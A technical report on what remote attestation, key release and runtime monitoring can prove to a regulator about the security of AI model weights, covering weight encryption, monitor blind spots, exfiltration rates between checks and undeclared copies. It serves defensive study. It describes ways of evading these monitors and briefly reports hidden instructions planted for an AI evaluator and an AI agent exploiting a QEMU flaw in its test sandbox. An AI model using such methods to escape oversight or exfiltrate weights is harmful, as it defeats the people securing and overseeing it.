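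The model may also get the answer wrong. If it wrongly reports a violation, the developer can submit further records to the box on appeal. If it wrongly reports no violation, the error is harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to appeal. The developer can also practise on an identical copy of the model until it finds text that misleads the model. Choosing at random among several models at the last moment would make this harder. Bicakci describes a similar threat in grant applications, where applicants might hide instructions to the AI evaluator in white text or file metadata, and proposes cleaning the documents and recording anything suspicious. These safeguards don't show that the developer supplied all of its records.

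A checking program might itself leak secrets. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises a system whose signed manifest lists the programs and data in a TEE but doesn't control how data moves between them, so two programs could together leak data. Limiting each output to a single bit helps, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can still identify one configuration among a million. The developer would therefore want to agree in advance on all the questions and how often the regulator may ask them.

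### From models to servers

These prototypes would need several changes before they could work on a weight store. The secret inputs would be configuration files, software inventories and access lists instead of model weights. The tests would be security rules, which somebody would have to write and defend, whereas Schnabl and colleagues could use published benchmarks.

Linking the verdict to the live system would need the most work. A test score applies to any server that loads a model with the right hash, but a security verdict applies only if the server measures every file that the check examined and loads nothing else that could invalidate the verdict. The WhatsApp audit showed that such files are easy to miss. Configurations also change far more often than a finished model, so the developer would have to rerun the checks after every change. Cost should be less of a problem, because a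 program that reads settings needs no GPU and finishes quickly.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that a verifier can choose which one to trust. This increases the risk to confidentiality, because each additional TEE receives the secrets and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

### Who checks the policy?

If the regulator can see neither the configuration nor the policy it is checked against, it learns from a pass only that the configuration satisfies the policy, and it has to trust whoever wrote the policy.

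Imamura accepts this objection. The design removes the need to trust the developer only if outsiders can inspect the build and audit programs. Otherwise, they must trust whoever vouches for those programs.

The usual reply is to measure and publish the policy itself. This works well for the checking program and for general rules, which contain no secrets. A thief would learn very little from a ban on remote logins, but could use a minimum kernel version to work out which flaws to try. A developer could therefore publish the general rules and put the exact versions and names in a confidential annex, which an auditor reads and approves. The appraiser would include the annex's hash in its evidence, so the regulator would know that nobody had swapped the annex since the auditor's review.

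The hash wouldn't show that the annex was any good. That judgement would rest with the auditor, while anybody could judge the published rules.

Publishing the rules also reveals what they leave out. If they don't mention management processors, a thief would know to attack those first. But outside experts would see the same gap and could tell the regulator. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that such scrutiny leads to quicker fixes, though it concedes that openness doesn't guarantee security. Publication is probably worth the risk, since the most capable attackers are likely to find an unguarded management processor anyway, while a regulator that sees only passing results is unlikely to find it.

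## What would attestation of a weight-storage system prove?

Suppose a developer keeps a trained model's encrypted weights on storage servers and the decryption keys in a key service. The inference machines, which answer users' requests, can decrypt the weights only if they run an approved image. The developer tells its regulator that someone who broke into the storage servers would get nothing usable. Whether attestation supports this claim depends mostly on the key service and little on the storage servers.

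### From startup to decrypted weights

A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the data key. The developer stores the encrypted data key next to the weights. The steps below combine the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

1. An inference machine starts a confidential VM from the approved image, and the processor measures it. The image contains a program that loads and runs models, but no weights or other secrets.
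2. The VM generates a key pair and keeps the private half in its encrypted memory.
3. The key service sends a nonce. The VM collects CPU and GPU evidence that covers the nonce and the VM's public key.
4. The key service compares the evidence with its release policy, which lists the approved measurements, firmware versions and settings. If anything doesn't match, it refuses.
5. If everything matches, the VM sends the encrypted data key. The key service decrypts it, encrypts it again with the VM's public key and sends it back.
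6. The VM recovers the data key, fetches the encrypted weights, and decrypts and checks them piece by piece.
7. The VM passes the weights to the GPUs over an encrypted connection and starts accepting requests.

An intruder who controls the host can relay these messages but can't read the data key, because only the VM has the private key from step 2.

The storage servers here only hand over encrypted files, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that encrypted weights can sit in less secure storage than the TEE that decrypts them. TPM quotes from the storage servers, which a regulator might request first, would therefore add little evidence of secrecy. They would still have some value, because a thief who copies the encrypted weights can keep them until someone leaks the key or breaks the cipher.

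Developers can build this with ordinary cloud products. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the U.S. standards agency NIST, describes a prototype that releases a key to an attested cloud VM, which then runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data.

The key service is both verifier and relying party, so the regulator takes no part in the exchange and sees only what the developer forwards. The log of key releases would be worth forwarding. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a log that records every attestation and key release but leaves out prompts, weights and keys, so such a log should reveal less than the raw evidence.

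### Checking a terabyte of weights

The machine could hash the weights at startup, as it does with the kernel, but at two gigabytes a second, hashing a terabyte would take over eight minutes at every restart. Because the weights are on a storage server outside the TEE, an intruder could also change some of them after the machine had hashed them and before it used them. And the measurement would change with every new model, although the same loading program can serve many models.

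Authenticated encryption avoids these problems. It splits the weights into pieces and computes a short tag for each piece as it encrypts it:

(c_i, t_i) = Enc(K, v_i, label_i, w_i)

Here w_i is piece number i of the weights, K is the data key, v_i is a value that must never repeat under the same key, c_i is the encrypted piece and t_i is its tag. The label isn't secret and might contain the model's name, its version and the piece number. When the machine decrypts a piece, it computes the tag again and stops if the result differs from t_i. Someone without the data key can't produce a valid tag for an altered piece. Because the tag also covers the label, an intruder can't swap two pieces or substitute one from an earlier version. The machine checks each piece once it is in protected memory, so an intruder can't change it between the check and its use.

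Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limits. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes at once, so a terabyte of weights must be split into at least 15 pieces. If the software picks v_i at random, the usual limit is about 4.3 billion pieces per key, because a repeated value would badly weaken the encryption. Disk encryption often uses 4-kilobyte pieces. At that size, a terabyte takes 244 million pieces, and the developer can encrypt the weights only 17 times before needing a new key. A training run that saved the weights every hour would reach that limit in less than a day. With 64-megabyte pieces, the developer would rarely reach it.

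A valid tag shows that someone with the data key encrypted the piece. It doesn't show that these are the weights that passed the developer's safety tests, because anyone with the data key, including every inference machine that has received it, could encrypt a different model and produce valid tags. If the regulator cares which model is running, the developer also needs a signed list of hashes, so that the machine can check each piece against it on arrival.

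### The key service's policy

In the measured-boot example, a machine with the approved software had a register value of 11, and a machine with an altered bootloader had 40. A key service whose policy lists only 11 will refuse to give the second machine the data key. If an administrator adds 40 to the list, the second machine gets the key. Its evidence is authentic and fresh, and the key service has followed its policy.

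An attacker may not need a machine that can attest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its keys with the same cloud provider. The attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the weights and the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to let the attacker's own account decrypt. All the inference machines continue to pass attestation. Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights, so the list of people with that permission matters more than almost anything the inference machines report.

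A policy can also become dangerous if nobody updates it. If the developer retires an image because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the policy's approved list, a thief can start the old image, exploit the flaw and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

NVIDIA's design has the same weak point. Its *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not stop, along with malicious images, flaws in the inference software, side channels and physical attacks. The design partly offsets this weakness by giving control of key release to a party that doesn't run the host. A frontier developer with its own data centres would probably control key release and run the host itself.

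Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but it leaves the weights exposed to policy edits and to the provider itself. A custom service on the developer's own machine removes those risks, but the developer then has to protect the keys and check attestation evidence correctly, both of which are hard. The third option is to run the service inside a TEE, which generates the key and never releases it.

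The TEE also makes it possible to attest the key service. If its evidence includes a hash of the release policy, as with the appraiser in a split verifier, the regulator can see that neither the code nor the policy has changed since an auditor approved them. If the code accepts a new policy only with two signatures, a single administrator can no longer add 40 to the list. The regulator also has less evidence to collect, because if the attested key service checks every machine before releasing a key, and the key cannot leave the service any other way, then every machine that received the key passed the check.

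That last condition is difficult to meet. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in encrypted memory and a power failure could destroy it. A developer will therefore want a backup, but if the backup key is kept in a safe, anyone who opens the safe can bypass the whole system. Updates create a similar problem because the old version of the key service has to transfer its keys to the new one. If one administrator can approve the transfer alone, that administrator can move the keys to a new version without the two-signature rule. A regulator should therefore ask about backups and key transfers before it asks about the inference machines.

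For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This wouldn't suit a popular chatbot, whose machines restart often, but it could suit a model that the developer has decided not to release.

### Twelve claims and the evidence for them

The table sorts claims a developer might make about this weight store. It assumes genuine hardware, reference values from an independent auditor, and evidence from both the inference machines and the key service.

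| Claim | Does the evidence prove it? | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The inference machines started the approved image | Yes | Applies only to machines that sent evidence |
| Debugging is off | Yes | The verifier must check both the CPU and the GPUs |
| The processors have current firmware | Yes | The verifier needs up-to-date version lists |
| Nobody can log in remotely | On conditions | The auditor has confirmed that the image has no login service and that no unmeasured setting can add one |
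| Stored weights are encrypted | On conditions | Attested software encrypted them, and the claim covers only the copies it wrote |
| Nobody has altered the weights | On conditions | The image checks every tag and stops on a failure, and nobody has misused the data key |
| Only approved images receive keys | On conditions | The evidence covers the key service's code and policy, and the key has no other way out |
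| Two people must approve a new image | On conditions | The key service's code requires two signatures, and two different people hold the signing keys |
| The key service logs every release | On conditions | Its code writes the entry before sending the key, and nobody can delete entries |
| Outbound traffic stays below a limit | Usually no bearing | The limit is normally in a separate network device, which would have to attest too |
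| No other copies of the weights exist | No bearing | A machine can't report on copies it has never handled |
| The approvers are trustworthy | No bearing | No measurement covers people |

"Stored weights are encrypted" is probably the most basic claim on the list, and RAND expects it from SL2 upwards. Yet attestation of the inference machines doesn't prove it. If a machine decrypts a file successfully, that file must have been encrypted, but an unencrypted copy could exist elsewhere. To prove more, the developer would have to attest the software that first encrypted the weights, and even that wouldn't rule out unencrypted copies made earlier.

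Whether people can log in remotely depends on which other images are on the key service's list. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* says that the image should disable remote and interactive login, but it allows for a "break-glass" path, a separately approved emergency way in. If that path is a second image with a login service, and the key service will release the data key to it, then people can log in to a machine with decrypted weights. A regulator that had seen evidence only from the normal image would not know this. The regulator should ask, or have the auditor ask, for every measurement on the list and a description of each.

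The two-person rule is the control whose name most overstates what attestation can prove. The key service's measurement can show that it requires signatures from two keys, but not that two people approved the request. One engineer might hold both keys, or the second approver might sign every request without reviewing it. The regulator would need staff records and interviews to find out.

The table is a rough version of the mapping from evidence to controls that Spina and colleagues have not yet published in full. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), an annex to their framework, describes the method.

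### How published designs compare

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their paper for three parties that distrust one another: the model's owner, the customer who sends it data, and the company that runs the machines. Each party can audit the source code of the program that handles the weights, and can check the finished program through a reproducible build or, failing that, by comparing it with the source code. A developer that runs its own model in its own data centre has no other party to convince, so the worked example needs an auditor, partly because the original design assumes parties that distrust one another.

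The paper also covers less than a regulator would want. It deals only with inference and doesn't cover the security of the connections between GPUs. It notes that an insecure backup of the weights could defeat all the other protections.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE that resists physical attacks, a key that the TEE generates and stores, and code that is specified in advance, audited and signed. The worked example doesn't meet the first requirement with commercial GPUs, whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It meets the second only if the key service runs in a TEE.

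The most demanding design is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This is the first draft of a standard by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft lists security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors but says that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. It puts every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a larger network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must have the highest level of vetting.

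The draft requires AI chips to attest their identity and firmware without relying on the host. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short of what they want. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, depend on a TEE in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code. The draft also calls for continuous attestation with tamper-evident logs.

In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the last line of defence is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave, rather than attestation. The limit is low enough that copying the weights out would take too long to be worthwhile, and it should still work if a thief has defeated the software and the attestation. A regulator that accepted attestation as a substitute for such a limit would be setting a lower standard than the draft.

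### Who uses this for their own weights?

No frontier developer appears to have shown publicly that it protects its main weight store, including its unreleased models, with attested key release. Several are clearly interested, and a few use related systems for other purposes.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Jason Clinton, then its security chief, was scheduled to give a talk called "Toward AI Security Level 4: Protecting Model Weights" at the 2024 Confidential Computing Summit, and the paper with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) followed in June 2025. The paper gives design principles but doesn't describe what Anthropic runs. Irregular presented it as a step toward letting developers deploy models with such guarantees.

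In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI listed trusted computing for AI chips first among six security measures, but described it as a future investment that still needed research. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, considers it likely that Anthropic is building a private cloud in which only attested machines decrypt the weights. It gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027. This is an outsider's guess, but it suggests that neither company had announced such a system when the post was written.

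The clearest case of a frontier developer protecting its own weights this way is SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises. Without this protection, customers could copy the model because they have the hardware. SpaceXAI has less commercial reason to use it in its own data centres, and nothing on the NVIDIA page indicates that it does.

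Other companies, such as Apple and Meta, use attested machines mainly to protect users' data, and Cohere's *Security Model* promises privacy for customers' prompts and answers. Signing the EU's Code of Practice doesn't show that a company uses attested TEEs, because they are optional under the code.

Immature software is a more plausible obstacle for developers than speed, which probably isn't holding them back, at least for inference. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that a TEE added less than 1% to response times for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs, in an unaudited research prototype. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wrote in October 2025 that no mature software packages combined attestation with the delivery of secrets, and that confidential computing was not sufficient on its own to secure a whole system. NIST and NVIDIA have since published step-by-step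 designs, so the software may be maturing.

Developers may use attested key release without saying so, since publicity would tell thieves something about their defences. A regulator can ask whether they use it, but should be careful with the word "attestation", which companies also use for a signed statement by a manager. RAND's short guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, also includes documents that record the approved uses of an AI model under attestation.

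### Training and research clusters

The worked example is the easy case because an inference image may stay the same for weeks, while researchers change their code every day. If 300 researchers each run three new versions a day, the key service needs 900 new reference values daily, and no auditor could review them all.

The developer could instead measure a fixed base image that runs only signed code. The measurement then stays the same, but the evidence shows only that every program had a valid signature, not that anyone reviewed it carefully. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach and accept the burden on researchers. Their draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, where training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings must take place. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights, including those that AI models write and run, take place in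 confined environments elsewhere.

Careful reviewers can still approve a program that leaks weights, and an attestation report would then list only approved code. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight when given its position. It looks harmless, but a researcher can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues worry about sequences of individually authorised operations that together extract the weights, and say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

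RAND also suggests letting researchers run any code they like inside a secure environment that limits total output, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would reduce the time to about 28 years. The regulator would then need evidence about the environment and its limiter, which rarely change, and could ignore the researchers' code. This seems the most promising use of attestation in a research cluster. But the limit has to apply to all researchers combined. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each researcher and, as an example, at most 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, they could copy out 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of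 a one-terabyte model.

Existing research tools are another obstacle. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can see unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary, which in research includes debuggers, analysis tools and checkpointing software. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives full access to the weights, so it fails to meet even the SL3 rules for researcher access.

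Training creates the weights, so if it happens outside a TEE, unencrypted weights exist before the key service has anything to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two options. The developer can harden the training servers as much as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word that they were destroyed. Or the developer can train inside TEEs and encrypt the weights before they leave, but the paper doesn't explain how to do this.

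Some designs do cover training. NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* packages training programs as well as inference services in a locked-down image. It warns that a confidential VM alone is not enough to protect a model, and adds controls on networking, storage and access. But FLARE is made for organisations that train a shared model on their separate data. A frontier training run is much harder to secure because thousands of GPUs exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues would require encryption on all links between chips in an enclave and keep each enclave in a single building. They concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

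For now, a regulator is likely to get its best evidence about models the developer has already released. The newest model, which a thief would want most, spends its first months in the research cluster, where the evidence is weakest.

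## Does the evidence stay true after the machine has started?

A measurement describes software just before it runs. Suppose an inference machine starts at nine o'clock with the approved software, so its register ends at 11 and it receives the data key. At ten, an intruder sends it a request that exploits a flaw in the approved model-serving program. The program now follows the intruder's instructions, which exist only in memory. The machine has not started a new kernel or opened a new file, so nothing has extended a register. At five past ten, the verifier sends a fresh nonce and gets back a genuine quote that still has the value 11.

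The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote at five past ten, but the measurements inside it date from nine. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. IMA, which hashes files as programs open them, could record a malicious program that the intruder launched from disk, but not a change to a program already in memory. Confidential VMs have the same gap, since AMD's launch measurement doesn't change while the VM runs. Gloria Z warns that if the intruder then takes over the kernel, they can alter programs, swap shared libraries and change configuration files.

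Requesting quotes more often doesn't help, because each quote repeats the same old measurements. The verifier needs new measurements of the running system.

### Three layers of evidence

Spina and colleagues wrote their draft framework mainly to close this gap. It sorts evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Question | When the machine collects it | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware? | Mainly at startup | Pass, fail |
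| Image | Is the loaded software what its owner intended? | At startup, and when containers start or change | Pass, fail |
| Runtime | Has the system stayed intact, and is it behaving normally? | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert, fail |

A failure in any layer fails the whole machine, but an alert is only logged, and the machine keeps its keys. Alerts let a developer learn what normal behaviour looks like before enforcing anything, but the developer can also leave the runtime layer in alert-only mode permanently. The runtime layer is also optional, and only the most thorough of the framework's three profiles includes it. The framework requires the machine to disclose which layers were active, so a regulator that receives a "pass" should check that disclosure.

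The developer sets the interval between checks and has to publish it with the results. An intruder might try to block the reports, so missing reports also count as a failure, by default after two intervals, or two minutes. Spina and colleagues call this a dead man's switch. They also recommend letting an authorised party demand an immediate check, which would let a regulator check the system without notice.

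When a machine fails, the key service revokes its keys. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the machine with a freshly started one instead of repairing it. The replacement has to pass every check before it gets any keys.

An inference machine has already received the data key and decrypted the weights, so revoking its keys stops only its next request. The expectation that a machine without keys becomes "effectively inert" is therefore too optimistic for a weight store. To interrupt a theft, somebody has to disconnect the machine or shut it down. The host can do either, even to a confidential VM.

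### What the runtime checks can see

Most of the runtime evidence comes from IMA and from eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel.

| What the monitor checks | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| Hash of the system call table, which directs programs' requests to the right kernel functions | An intruder redirecting those requests to malicious code |
| Hash of the interrupt table, which does the same for signals from hardware | Similar redirection |
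| List of loaded kernel modules | Unapproved code added to the kernel |
| Structure of the kernel's memory | Hidden processes and other advanced tampering |
| Programs started | An unexpected command shell |
| Outbound connections | Data going to an unapproved address |
| Each program's usual pattern of system calls | A program that suddenly behaves differently |

Checking the structure of the kernel's memory is the most thorough of these, but it needs a specialised service, and the framework doesn't prescribe one. A developer can use simpler checks if it discloses their limits.

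Spina and colleagues acknowledge that those limits are considerable. Linux's built-in debugging tools, such as kprobes and ftrace, can attach new code to a kernel function. An intruder with enough rights can use them to redirect the function without changing either table or adding a module. A thorough monitor would list all such hooks and compare them with an expected list. An intruder might also need to change only one value in memory, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator, and neither the kernel checks nor the behavioural checks would detect it.

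The connection check covers where data goes but not what it contains. An inference machine sends answers to users all day, so an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. They could also hide data in DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Inspecting these queries is optional under the framework.

Two further gaps matter particularly for AI. Much of the software that runs models is written in Python, which can load or generate code while it runs, and IMA may fail to measure that code. GPUs hold the decrypted weights while the model is running, but they have no standard way yet to report their behaviour.

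### How much could leave between checks?

Suppose an intruder takes over a machine just after it passes a check, and a later check would catch the intruder. Assume also that the model's weights take up one terabyte and the machine can send data at 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second.

| Time | Event | Data copied out |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The machine passes a check, and the intruder starts copying | 0 |
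| 12:01:00 | The next check is due | 75 GB |
| 12:02:00 | If the intruder has blocked the reports, the dead man's switch triggers | 150 GB |
| 12:13:20 | Without any intervention, the copy is complete | 1,000 GB |

In this case, continuous attestation would protect most of the file. The intruder would get 7.5% of it if the machine failed the next check, or 15% by blocking the reports, provided that somebody disconnected the machine at once.

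The result is worse for smaller models and faster links. A 100-gigabyte model would be copied out in 80 seconds, before the switch triggered. RAND advises assuming that only a tenth of the file is useful, in which case even the terabyte model might be lost in that time. At 100 gigabits a second, the whole terabyte would take 80 seconds to copy.

The most an intruder can copy before the switch triggers is:

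D = 2 × t × b

Here t is the interval between checks and b is the speed of the link. To keep D below 1% of the terabyte on the slower link, the developer would have to check every four seconds. That may be too often for a full check of the kernel's memory.

Reducing the output limit, b, works much better. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, an intruder could copy about 13 kilobytes in two minutes. A regulator should therefore ask about the output limit first. The interval matters most for machines that need a fast connection to the outside world, such as those serving a popular chatbot.

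### When approved software turns out to be flawed

Evidence can also go out of date when nobody has touched the machine. An auditor approves a kernel on Monday, and on Thursday somebody publishes a serious flaw in it. The machine's register still holds 11, which matches the reference value, but that value now identifies a kernel that an intruder knows how to attack.

AI has made this happen much more often. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that, in one run, confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them, for $1.2 million. Each flaw let an ordinary user or program gain full administrator rights. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), the system wrote a working exploit for every flaw, at about $1,280 each. Hacking contests pay between $20,000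 and $70,000 for a comparable exploit. The AI agents searched only about 7% of the kernel's code, so there are probably more flaws to find.

It isn't clear how soon a thief could do the same. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the model as unreleased, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber.

These flaws are less dangerous to a weight store than you might expect from their number. To use them, an intruder must already be running code on the machine, for instance through a flaw in the model-serving program. And only 21 of the exploits for administrator rights worked on a hardened system that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest, which exposes much less of the kernel to attack. This is good evidence for small, stripped-down images. But 21 is still a lot, since contest participants demonstrated only 26 such exploits in all of 2026.

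*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used AI to find several kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, without already having access to the machine. The flaw in the title also weakens old evidence, because machines that passed attestation years ago may have had it all along, and no verifier could have detected it.

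Official counts of CVEs, the numbered entries in a public list of known flaws, show the same trend. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports that Linux versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each, while version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. The article cautions that the increase doesn't in itself mean Linux has become less secure, because these are old flaws that developers have now repaired. But each repair may give a verifier a reason to stop accepting the previous version.

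Attackers also don't have to wait as long for a flaw to become known. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*, Linux's developers now treat any flaw found with AI as public, because different researchers often find the same one at nearly the same time, sometimes on the same day. The developers release fixes for public flaws without delay, but may hold back a fix for a secret flaw for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

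A published fix protects only the machines that install it, and AI has become much better at attacking the rest. Anthropic tested two of its models on flaws in Firefox that the browser's next version had fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181.

### Minimum versions and revocation

Processors report their firmware versions as numbers, so the verifier's policy can set a minimum for each component and fail any machine below it. When AMD fixes a flaw, the developer or the regulator raises the minimum. Every older version then fails, so an intruder can't get around the policy by reinstalling old firmware.

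Hashes have no such order. Suppose the patched kernel has the digest 29, so that the register ends at 64 instead of 11 (4429 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 64). Nobody can tell from these two numbers which kernel is newer. The verifier has to accept both while the developer installs the patch, and then somebody has to remove 11 from the list of accepted values. An expiry date on every reference value would make the removal automatic. WhatsApp already uses expiry dates, with a limit of three weeks.

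Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle for its stable releases because of the bugs AI has found. A developer that builds its images on Ubuntu could therefore need new reference values at least every two weeks.

Removing 11 from the list doesn't take the data key away from machines that received it while 11 was valid. The developer also has to restart those machines with the new kernel.

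The verifier also has to find out that a flaw exists. The framework requires the image layer to confirm that a machine contains exactly the components in its software inventory, but comparing that inventory with a database of known flaws is optional. A machine could therefore pass the image check with a component known to be vulnerable. A regulator should require this comparison, which an auditor could do with inventories already on file.

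Gloria Z argues that machines with old firmware should count as insecure as soon as a patch comes out. This describes the risk correctly but is too strict as a legal rule. A deadline of a few days to patch flaws that an intruder could plausibly reach, and longer for the rest, seems more workable. The auditor would have to decide which flaws belong in each group, which is a substantial job when a single kernel version has more than 1,500 fixes.

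Attestation also has a clear advantage over a written assurance here. If a developer says it has installed an urgent patch on all 200 of its servers, but 180 report 64 and 20 still report 11, the regulator can see that 20 remain unpatched and track them from day to day.

### Can a monitor be believed after an intruder takes over the kernel?

eBPF monitoring mostly can't provide reliable evidence once an intruder controls the kernel, because the eBPF programs run inside the kernel and see what it shows them. The intruder could give the monitor a clean copy of the system call table, leave a malicious program out of the list of processes, or switch IMA off.

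The intruder might also sign false reports directly. If a split verifier's appraiser keeps its signing key in memory that the VM's kernel can read, the intruder can copy the key and send a "pass" every 60 seconds, so the dead man's switch never triggers. The hardware doesn't prevent this either, because software inside the VM can still request a genuine AMD report with the correct launch measurement and a fresh nonce.

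The monitor is still useful before an intruder controls the kernel, because taking it over usually requires several steps, and one of them may start an unexpected program or open an unapproved connection. The intruder can't withdraw an alert that the monitor sent immediately and an outside log recorded, but may have time to delete one held for the next 60-second report. A careful intruder could avoid alerts by rehearsing on a copy of the image until nothing triggered one.

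AMD's four privilege levels make a stronger design possible. Spina and colleagues' design lets the appraiser run at the highest level, with the VM's operating system two or three levels below it. The kernel then can't alter the appraiser or read a signing key kept at the appraiser's level. The appraiser can inspect the kernel's memory directly, so it doesn't have to rely on the kernel to report what is there.

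This makes the checks of the kernel's tables and memory much more credible. It helps less with the records of started programs and outbound connections if these still come from eBPF programs in the kernel below. The appraiser also needs an accurate model of the kernel's memory layout, which changes between versions.

The isolating layer is also software and may have flaws. OpenNET reports that during OpenAI's run, one of the AI agents was attacking a kernel flaw when its test machine kept crashing. The agent traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the program that isolated the test machine from its host, and another stage of the system then wrote an exploit for the QEMU flaw.

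A device outside the machine avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the kernel's reports. A network device that counts outgoing bytes will count them correctly even if everything the server reports is false. Regular restarts also help, since they remove an intruder who exists only in memory and force the machine to pass attestation again. But a daily restart would come too late to stop a copy that takes 13 minutes, and the intruder can return the same way if the developer hasn't fixed the flaw.

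## How would a regulator know that every machine and every copy is covered?

Suppose 240 machines in a weight store pass attestation every day. If only those machines can decrypt the weights, coverage is complete. If 250 machines can decrypt them, coverage is 96%, and nobody outside the company knows what the other ten are running. The regulator receives the same 240 passes in both cases, because only machines that respond to attestation requests produce evidence.

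Researchers have studied this problem mostly for treaties under which states would check each other's use of AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking that declared uses follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges. A developer can prove that a machine exists by showing it, but has nothing to show that would prove there are no others.

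### A model fits on one drive

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a 2-terabyte laptop drive, which is about the size of a stick of chewing gum.

Copying a model's weights doesn't change the original, so every machine that passed attestation before the copy will still pass afterwards. A drive holding the copy can be stored unplugged and never send anything to a verifier. If the copy is encrypted, a thief still needs the data key to read it, so the regulator should worry mainly about unencrypted copies.

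Harack and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Weights are data, so a regulator who can account for a developer's chips may still know very little about copies of the developer's models.

### A second virtual machine on the same server

A confidential VM's evidence describes that VM and the processor it runs on, but not the other VMs on the server. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential VM that runs a different model or skips all monitoring. The processor isolates the two VMs from each other, so the attested VM can't detect the second one.

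Even a small hidden share of a large data centre can do a lot of computing. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and 1% of that capacity goes unreported:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds

MIRI, an AI safety research organisation, has proposed a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for training runs. Gloria Z estimates that a run of this size would take "about 100 days". The exact figure is 116 days, so the estimate is sound, but it assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 290 days.

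The hidden GPUs matter more for weight security because they could be used to run a stolen model, and that takes far fewer GPUs. Pour Demain ran a model with 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs in its test, and 1% of 10,000 GPUs is enough for twelve such servers. But a second VM can't decrypt the weights just by being on the same server. If the key service releases keys only to approved images, the second VM needs either an approved image or an unencrypted copy of the weights from somewhere else.

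### The cuckoo attack

Even when a machine answers, its quote may come from another machine, because a TPM quote doesn't show which server the TPM is in. Server 17, with the altered bootloader, could forward the regulator's nonce to healthy server 18 and return server 18's quote. The nonce and the register value would both be correct.

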